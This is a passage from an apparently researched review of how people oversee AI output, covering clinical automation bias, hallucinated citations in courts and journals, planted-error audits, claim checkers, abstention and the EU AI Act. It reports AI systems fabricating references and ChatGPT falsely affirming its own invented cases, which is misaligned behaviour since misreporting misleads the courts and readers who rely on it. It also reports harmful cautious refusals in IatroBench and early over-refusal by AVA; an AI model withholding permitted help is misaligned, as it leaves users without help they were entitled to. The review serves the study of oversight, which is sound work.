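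*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

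| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. A real product that failed in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in clinical use for long, so the percentages don't apply to practice. The study also concerns images, and the suggestion was a single category with no supporting argument.

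Two randomised trials tested doctors with deliberately wrong advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases.

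Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These figures are averages over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it compares flawed advice only with error-free advice and doesn't show whether doctors would have done better alone.

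Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors received wrong advice in three of the six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and an accuracy rating for each case, marked with a traffic-light color. The researchers calculated these ratings using three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the colors showed which cases to suspect, the gain may come from the extra information as much as from extra care.

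In both trials, doctors received wrong advice far more often than they would from a good model in ordinary use. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so doctors might catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare. On the other hand, real patients can answer questions and return with new symptoms, which might help doctors catch errors they would miss in a written case. Consistent with the loop, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, finds that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify independently. If so, experts may look least closely at the answers that most need their attention.

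### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects people while they are looking at a machine's advice, whereas loss of skill would show up after the machine is switched off. The best-known evidence for loss of skill comes from colonoscopy.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on live video. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

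A six-point drop is large for experienced doctors in so short a time, and it may have other explanations. After the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to the date, but the comparison between the earlier and later periods was observational. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did more colonoscopies in the later period, and busier doctors may miss more.

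Even if the software caused the drop, the finding may not carry over to language models, because the software recognizes images. Spotting a small shape on a moving video depends on perception and attention, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for a marker could plausibly lose the habit of scanning. Judging whether two trials support a claim about sleep takes different skills, which might fade more slowly or in another way. The evidence for language models is thinner. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a year-long study of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools on hospital rotations, but the study measured their critical thinking by self-report. Self-report is a weak test of this loss, since people who have stopped noticing errors have no reason to report it.

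### References to works that do not exist

A made-up reference is one of the easiest errors to catch, because searching for it usually takes a minute. When one reaches a judge or the readers of a journal, probably nobody looked it up first.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

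The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, when *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count. Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

New cases have become less frequent this year. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

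The database counts only errors that a court noticed, so a fall in the count, like the pharmacy's shorter list, is ambiguous. Fewer fakes may be reaching the courts, which is Charlotin's explanation, or fewer people may be catching them. Charlotin's explanation seems more likely. Opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look, judges have learned from the scandals what to look for, and free tools now find fake cases in seconds, all of which should have pushed the count up. But the remaining errors may be harder to see. Hicks describes a test of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes gave up points their client could have kept, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases in such a brief are real, so looking them up by name won't reveal the problem.

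In science, there is no opposing party to check a paper's references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles, and three preprint servers, where researchers post work before peer review. Software searched for each title in academic databases and then on Google Scholar. Some real works are missing from all of these, so the researchers used the share of unmatched titles before ChatGPT's release as a baseline and counted only the excess.

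By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.2% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology, to 1.9% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences and law. If the trend held through December, the four collections gained about 147,000 nonexistent references in 2025. Most affected papers contain only a few, so they are hard for readers to spot.

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how many of these references the existing checks removed. About 79% of those in submissions to arXiv, the largest of the servers, passed its moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85% of the nonexistent references were still there after peer review, editing and the authors' own revisions.

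Audits of AI conferences found the same thing on a smaller scale. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Software flagged suspicious references and the researchers checked them by hand. In 2024, 20 papers (0.3%) cited a work that doesn't exist. In 2025, 275 papers (2.6%) did, and the share reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year. The researchers warn that authors may have copied some of these references from faulty online records, so a nonexistent reference doesn't prove that the author used AI.

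GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. The company sells detection software, but its staff checked each case, and the references are public. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the references by type and found that two thirds were entirely made up. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Another had already appeared in an early version of a different paper, whose authors later removed the reference, so invented references can spread from paper to paper.

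Consultants have published hallucinated material too. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, 2026) covers a report on AI that contained hallucinations, and Ansari mentions that Deloitte refunded 98,000 Australian dollars.

These counts show how easily errors pass through institutions that people trust to check, but not that reviewers check less than they used to. Few reviewers ever looked up every reference, and they had little reason to when inventing one required deliberate fraud. Authors are probably the ones who check less now. An author who found and read a paper before citing it had already verified that it existed.

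### Measuring detection with planted errors

Many organisations require a person to approve AI output before anyone uses it, and they can easily record how often that person approves it unchanged. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that a high approval rate can result from either a strong model or a "ceremonial review". Two hypothetical teams, neither of which ever rejects a correct answer, show why the approval rate can't distinguish these two cases.

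| Per 1,000 answers | Wrong | Rejected | Approved | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| Poor model, idle reviewer | 100 | 20 | 980 | 80 |

Both reviewers approve 98% of the answers. To tell them apart, a manager can slip in wrong answers that she has prepared herself. If she plants 50, the careful reviewer finds all of them and the idle one finds about 10, or 20%. She can then also estimate how many real errors there were:

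real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

The idle reviewer reported 20 real errors and caught 20% of the planted ones, which gives an estimate of 20/0.20 = 100 real errors. The estimate is rough because there were so few planted errors. A reviewer who finds 10 of 50 could have a true detection rate from about 11% to 33%, which puts the number of real errors between about 60 and 180, or three to nine times what the reviewer reported.

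If 100 errors had been planted at the pharmacy, the staff would have found about 16 of them at the start and 4 after they cut back on checking. This test would have revealed the decline in error detection while the list of known errors was getting shorter.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the manager's planted errors are easier to spot, she will underestimate how many real errors reviewers miss. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual, and somebody has to remove the planted errors before anyone acts on them.

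The test also has to include right answers, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every planted error. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, therefore measures appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Research on trust can have the same ambiguity as the approval rate. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers commonly count how often users follow an AI's predictions. This count can indicate whether users' trust is appropriate only if the researchers also vary the AI's reliability.

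The trials with doctors used planted errors in a laboratory setting. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to run similar tests in ordinary work, with periodic blind sets of test cases and controlled faults in live systems, but they report no results from this.

### When relying more is right

The obvious objection to all this is that people should check a better system less. A check is worth making if

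(chance of an error) × (chance of noticing it) × (harm avoided) > (cost of the check)

With the pharmacy's original model, the staff find one error for every 25 checks. With the better model, they need about 62 checks to find one. If each check takes five minutes, finding an error takes about five hours instead of two. That time is well spent if the error is a tenfold overdose, but not if it is a misspelled brand name. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related conclusion mathematically. In its model, users benefit from a signal that shows where an AI is unreliable, but the benefit shrinks as the AI becomes more reliable overall.

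This is a good argument for checking less only if somebody knows how often the model is wrong, and the pharmacy staff don't. Their 50 checks a month find an average of 0.8 errors with the better model and 2 with the old one, so they would need many months to tell the two apart. They may be right to check less, but they can't tell from their own experience. Until someone audits the model, they are accumulating what Kasneci and Kasneci call a debt.

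A stronger objection may be that AI also catches errors that people make. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw CORA's answer, with sources, and could change their own. CORA is a retrieval system that runs on an open-weight Llama model. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

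| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 |

CORA helped doctors correct about half of their errors, and they corrected nearly five wrong answers for each right one they abandoned. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, which is better than the doctors did with its help. This is a common result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses both as a first and as a second opinion, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly beat the AI by itself. The doctors using CORA would have made fewer mistakes by relying on it more, so underreliance is a concern as well as overreliance.

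In the same data, doctors rejected CORA's wrong answers less often when a source seemed to support them. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right when working alone and CORA was wrong, and the doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been more tempting. Still, citations that fail to justify an answer are common enough to make this a practical concern.

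In another 44 decisions, the doctor and CORA were both wrong, and none of these doctors ended up with the right answer. An AI can point out a human error only if it doesn't make the same one, and when the two agree, nobody has a reason to look further.

Software has also found errors that human reviewers missed, including the fabricated references at NeurIPS. People don't need to preserve the skill of looking up titles by hand if a program does it better. But as Hicks notes, such a tool only confirms that a case exists, and someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

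In the CORA study, each doctor answered only 16 questions and had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's, which people rarely do in ordinary use. The study therefore measures how much a second opinion helps doctors whose own judgement is intact. It can't show whether, after a year of using CORA, they would still answer 70.8% of questions correctly on their own or still resist its errors in 31 of 48 cases.

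If the doctors had copied CORA every time, they would have made 92 errors instead of 128. But they would have caught none of CORA's mistakes, and if an update had made CORA worse, their answers would have become worse too.

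## How to organise work so that support stays visible

People can catch an AI system's mistakes without redoing all its work if each claim reaches them with its evidence. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that systems show the exact passages they used, separate evidence from inference, date what they retrieve, show conflicting sources and abstain when the evidence is too weak. Marchal and colleagues similarly ask for claims that people can test and technical records of where information came from. Neither paper tests a complete workflow of this kind, and nobody else seems to have done so, but researchers have tested several of its parts.

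### The supplement answer, claim by claim

Imagine a clinic that is writing a leaflet on sleep for its patients, many of whom work shifts. A pharmacist asks a chatbot with web search for a paragraph on the supplement and gets this:

> Research shows that this supplement improves sleep. In a clinical trial, people with insomnia slept longer on it than on a placebo. It calms the nervous system, so it should also help healthy people on stressful nights. It is safe to take every day.

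The first, second and last sentences link to the small trial. (The trials are the invented ones from earlier sections, with a few more invented details.)

The pharmacist, or software she uses, splits the draft into claims that can each be right or wrong independently. The third sentence contains two claims, so there are five in total. Each claim has to keep its qualifiers, because if "with insomnia" is dropped, the checker will judge a different claim from the one in the draft.

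She then attaches to each claim the exact passage meant to support it, with its date, because a link to a whole paper leaves the reader too much to search. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* describes a system for governments that shows the source and the answer side by side and draws a box around the text the answer is based on.

A separate checker, a person or another model, compares each claim with its passage. The checker sees nothing else from the draft, because fluent surrounding text can make a weak claim look better than it is. Each claim then receives one of four labels.

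| Claim | Passage attached | What the checker finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement improves sleep. | Small trial, 2019 | The passage covers only adults with insomnia. | Unsupported |
| People with insomnia slept longer on it than on a placebo. | Small trial, 2019 | The passage says so and gives the gain as nine minutes. | Stated in the source |
| It calms the nervous system. | None | There is nothing to compare it with. | From the model's memory |
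| It should help healthy people on stressful nights. | None | It follows from the claim above, if that is true. | Inferred |
| It is safe to take every day. | Small trial, 2019 | The passage does not mention safety. | Unsupported |

A claim from memory may well be true, but somebody has to find a source before the clinic prints it. An inference is no better supported than the claim it is based on, which here comes from memory.

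None of this would turn up the larger trial, because the checker only judges claims in the draft, and the draft doesn't mention it. Finding conflicting results takes a separate search, such as "supplement no effect on sleep". That search brings up the 2023 trial, in which 600 healthy adults slept no better on the supplement. The pharmacist puts the two results side by side and says who took part in each trial, so that readers can see why the results differ.

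The clinic also needs a rule about when to abstain, and it should set the rule before anyone sees the draft. A simple one is to make no promise to a group that no trial has studied. The rule applies to single claims, so the leaflet can report on people with insomnia and still decline to say anything about shift workers. The revised paragraph reads:

> In a 2019 trial, 40 adults with insomnia slept nine minutes longer on the supplement than on a placebo. We found no other trial in people with insomnia. A 2023 trial of 600 healthy adults found no benefit. We found no trial in shift workers and no evidence on daily use, so we can't say whether the supplement would help you on night shifts or is safe to take every day.

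It is about two thirds longer than the draft and much less encouraging. The wording "We found no other trial" is deliberate, because a search can't prove that no other trial exists.

Finally, a named person decides what to do and explains why. Kasneci and Kasneci want a field where the operator writes this explanation in their own words. The pharmacist might write: "Not recommended. Nine minutes is too little to matter to most patients, and we have no evidence on shift workers, who are the most likely to ask." A colleague who thinks nine minutes does matter can then see which judgement to dispute, which she couldn't do if the pharmacist had only ticked a box marked "approved".

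### What an automated checker removes

Five claims are easy to check by hand, but a long research report may contain 40 or more, which makes an automated checker attractive. In a report where 10 of 40 claims lack support, for example, a checker might flag 8 of those 10 but also flag 3 sound claims by mistake.

| | In the draft | Flagged | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 10 | 8 | 2 |
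| Sound claims | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| All claims | 40 | 11 | 29 |

If the team deletes all 11 claims the checker flags, the share of unsupported claims falls from 10 of 40 (25%) to 2 of 29 (about 7%), but the team also loses three sound claims. If a person reads the flagged claims instead and keeps those three, 2 of 32 claims remain unsupported (about 6%).

This hypothetical checker judges 35 of the 40 claims correctly, or 87.5%. In small checks, the judge in HalluHard agreed with people 88% of the time, and the method that traced errors through research pipelines did so 76% of the time. A single accuracy figure leaves out what a user most needs to know. The three checkers below each judge 35 of 40 claims correctly.

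| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Sound claims flagged | Claims left | Unsupported among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 of 10 | 0 of 30 | 35 | 5 (14%) |
| The one above | 8 of 10 | 3 of 30 | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Strict | 10 of 10 | 5 of 30 | 25 | 0 |

A checker that approved every claim would be right 75% of the time on this report. Anyone choosing a checker should therefore ask what share of unsupported claims it catches and what share of sound claims it flags, measured on documents like their own.

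### When writer and checker make the same mistake

The calculation applies the checker's 80% catch rate equally to every error. In practice the rate will vary between errors if the writer and the checker are the same model, or models that learned from much the same text. If 4 of the 10 unsupported claims come from a misconception that both models picked up in training, the checker passes all 4. If it catches 5 of the other 6 and flags 3 sound claims as before, 32 claims remain, 5 of them unsupported. The share of unsupported claims falls from 25% to only 16%, and a second checker with the same misconception could remove at most one of the remaining five.

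In the supplement case, a model trained on dozens of articles that say the supplement works may treat a passage about adults with insomnia as ample support for "improves sleep". A checker built on that model is likely to do the same. Both will also miss a warning on page ten if they receive only the abstract.

The extreme case is using a model to check its own output. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) gives an example from *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case with the invented decisions. When the decisions were questioned, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were. Because ChatGPT had invented the decisions, this check could not be relied on to reveal the error.

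IatroBench tests models' medical answers and measures, among other things, the harm done by withholding help. A physician rated many of the models' cautious refusals as harmful. A language model used as a judge found no such harm in 73% of the responses that the physician considered harmful, and its agreement with the physician was barely better than chance. These results concern harm, so they don't give an error rate for citation checkers. But they show that an automated judge can miss most failures of one kind, possibly because it treats a refusal as safe for the same reason that the other models refuse.

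Using a checker from another developer may help, though the big developers all train on much of the same public web text. Ordinary software, without a language model, can confirm that a quoted passage occurs on the cited page, that a figure in the claim also occurs in the passage, and that the page is recent enough. To test the checks that do need a language model, a team can plant errors, as the previous section described. It should take them from mistakes that its own writing model has made, because errors that a person invents may be exactly the ones that both models catch easily.

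### AVA, a system that declines to answer

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a World Bank project that tested abstention with real users. Its system, AVA (also known as AVA-AI), answers questions about policy and development using only World Bank reports. More than 2,200 professionals in 116 countries took part in the 2025 evaluation, nearly all of them from outside the bank.

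In AVA, one model drafts the answer and ties each claim to a passage. A second model then compares the draft's sentences with the evidence and computes two scores. Coverage is the share of claims with direct support in the documents, and agreement is how consistent the sources are with one another. If either score falls below a fixed threshold, or the evidence is too thin or contradictory, AVA declines to answer, gives a reason and suggests other ways to ask the question.

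At first the collection held about 50 reports, and AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. On 9 July 2025 the team expanded it to more than 4,000 reports, chosen partly based on which questions had gone unanswered. The refusal rate dropped below 10% and stayed there, with no change to the threshold for answering.

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt state in their later paper that users took the early refusals as a sign of limited capability. Reactions in the original account are more mixed. Repeated refusals led "some users" to switch to other tools, and two of the 20 people interviewed saw refusals as a weakness of the system. One of them said that if AVA kept answering "I don't know", "I'm just going to go and use Google". Another interviewee found the phrase rude, but most welcomed it, and one called it "half of the answer" because it pointed to a gap in the research.

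The users who blamed the system in the early months were largely right. When AVA had only 50 reports, it usually declined because it lacked the documents, so its refusals didn't indicate the state of the evidence. A refusal should make clear whether the collection has nothing on the question or studies exist but don't settle it. For the shift workers, "we found no trial" would mean something very different from "trials disagree".

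In the supplement case, however, two trials with different results could lower AVA's agreement score until the system declined to answer, although the most useful reply would present both trials. Agreement among reports from one institution is also not the same as independent confirmation.

The accuracy of AVA's answers is harder to judge. The evaluation used logs, surveys and interviews, none of which measures how often a cited page supports its claim. Interviewees reported no mismatches, but they mostly opened citations when a claim was surprising or contained a number, so they would probably have missed a plausible error. AVA's drafting and verification models are both fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models, so the verification model may miss errors that the drafting model tends to make. A collection 80 times as large also contains many more passages that look relevant, so part of the fall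 in refusals could come from weak matches that the verification model accepted. Karnatak and colleagues warn that people may stop checking a system they trust.

### Making people think before they accept

Passages and labels help only readers who look at them. Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on it before chatbots were common, and reported it in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, about three quarters of which were correct.

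Some participants immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. Others went through one of three forcing steps: clicking to see the suggestion, making their own choice first, or waiting 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. The three steps worked about equally well, so the table combines them. It covers the choice of which ingredient to remove, for the 199 people whose data the researchers kept.

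| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people made the right choice more than three times as often with a forcing step as with an explanation, a gain of 19 points, though they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered the share of right choices by about 5 points, from about 72% with an explanation to about 67%.

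These two effects cancel when the share of wrong suggestions, e, satisfies

19 · e = 5 · (1 − e)

which gives e ≈ 0.21. If the same figures held for an AI that is wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by about 4 points overall. They are rough, and people might respond differently to a better system. But the calculation suggests keeping such steps for decisions where following a bad recommendation costs far more than rejecting a good one, and Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend them for high-impact actions.

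Participants rated the system as more complex with a forcing step (2.95 on a five-point scale) than with a plain explanation (2.64). They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it again, but these differences were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a safeguard works. The waiting version added more than six minutes to each block of 13 questions, in a study that took 15 minutes on average.

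More recent results are weaker. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed five documents written by GPT-4o, each with the plan the model had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan, another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group clicked "Proceed".

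The experiment doesn't show that any of these questions is better than asking no question, although according to the abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered it accepted flawed documents less often than people who got the what-if question, but not significantly less often than the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of an accurate verdict were lower with the assumptions question than with no question, the reverse of the order in the raw results. The groups did not differ in how demanding they found the work. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although the group that got it accepted flawed documents most often.

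Other studies have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The steps were least effective for people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a chatbot's answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with a model's advice. The researchers added a disclaimer to the advice, highlighted its uncertain parts, or left the answer implicit. People relied less on wrong advice, but they generally got no better at telling when to follow advice. In some cases they became more confident after following bad advice or rejecting good advice.

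*AI Watchdog* also cites a series of five studies with 731 people that may explain part of this. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A forcing step makes people stop, but putting the source passage beside the claim makes checking easier. In the leaflet case, the passage lets the pharmacist see in ten seconds that the trial studied "adults with insomnia". If she were instead asked a question about the chatbot's assumptions, she would still have to find the paper.

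### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this a legal duty. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

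These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A general chatbot that answers a question about a supplement would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

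Awareness is a modest requirement. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that fluent, confident text may make automation bias more likely than older software did. This is plausible, but none of the studies it reviewed tested it directly. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that human review is only nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. The Act covers authority fairly well, but it doesn't require an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A company could therefore train its staff and write down their powers without knowing whether oversight works.

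### Time, tired reviewers and labels nobody reads

If a person needs three minutes to compare a claim with its passage, 40 claims take two hours. Reading only the 11 that a checker flags takes 33 minutes. Some passages, such as those in law, take longer because, as Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt point out, the reader must also work out whether a passage is the court's ruling or a non-binding remark, and whether the ruling is still valid.

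AVA's results give little reason to expect a large time saving overall. The World Bank team randomly gave some applicants access and made others wait, and the two groups reported saving about the same amount of time with AI tools. The 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week in the abstract come from comparing people who returned to AVA with people who used it once, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to come back to it. Between the two surveys, reported savings fell among both returning and one-time users. They fell by 1.8 to 3.3 hours less among those who returned, but this difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The abstract's figures seem to add to this difference the gap that already existed between returning and one-time users at the start.

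Clinics and companies can limit the effort this takes by matching it to the stakes. Kasneci and Kasneci propose three levels for the actions of AI agents, and the same division would suit written work. Software handles low-risk items alone, a person confirms medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and high-risk ones need an independent check. The leaflet is probably medium-risk, while a dosing table would be high-risk.

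Warnings become less reliable as drafts improve. The checker in the example flags 80% of unsupported claims and 10% of sound ones. When 10 of 40 claims lack support, 8 of its 11 flags are correct. If a better writing model leaves only 1 claim in 40 unsupported, the checker produces on average 0.8 correct flags and 3.9 false ones per report, so only about one flag in six is correct. A reviewer who has rightly dismissed the last five flags will be tempted to dismiss the sixth. The team would then need a checker with fewer false alarms, even if it missed slightly more unsupported claims. The forcing experiments of Buçinca and Ghosh lasted between 15 minutes and an hour, too short to show how people respond to a warning they have seen every day for a year.

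Labels can also gain readers' trust when no one has checked the claims. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had attached them at random. Labels such as "stated in the source" could easily have the same effect. A chatbot asked to label its own claims can also easily write the labels without comparing the claims with any passage. The paper examines prompts that people share online to get chatbots to cite reputable sources or express proper uncertainty, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic offered no tool to confirm that a model had followed such instructions.

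Labels are more likely to be meaningful if they have consequences. Software could refuse to export a paragraph that contains a claim marked "unsupported", and could copy the source passage along with a claim when someone pastes it into a slide. People can also write "looks fine" in the reasons field instead of giving a real argument. A supervisor who reads a few entries each month and asks about any that give no real reason would probably improve them more than a minimum word count would.

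Even a well-run system will mislabel some claims. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt use the term "misinformed deference" for cases where a user considers a signal carefully and relies on it, but the signal is misleading. In the 40-claim report, 2 of the 29 claims that pass the checker have no support, and a reader who trusts the labels will look at those two last.
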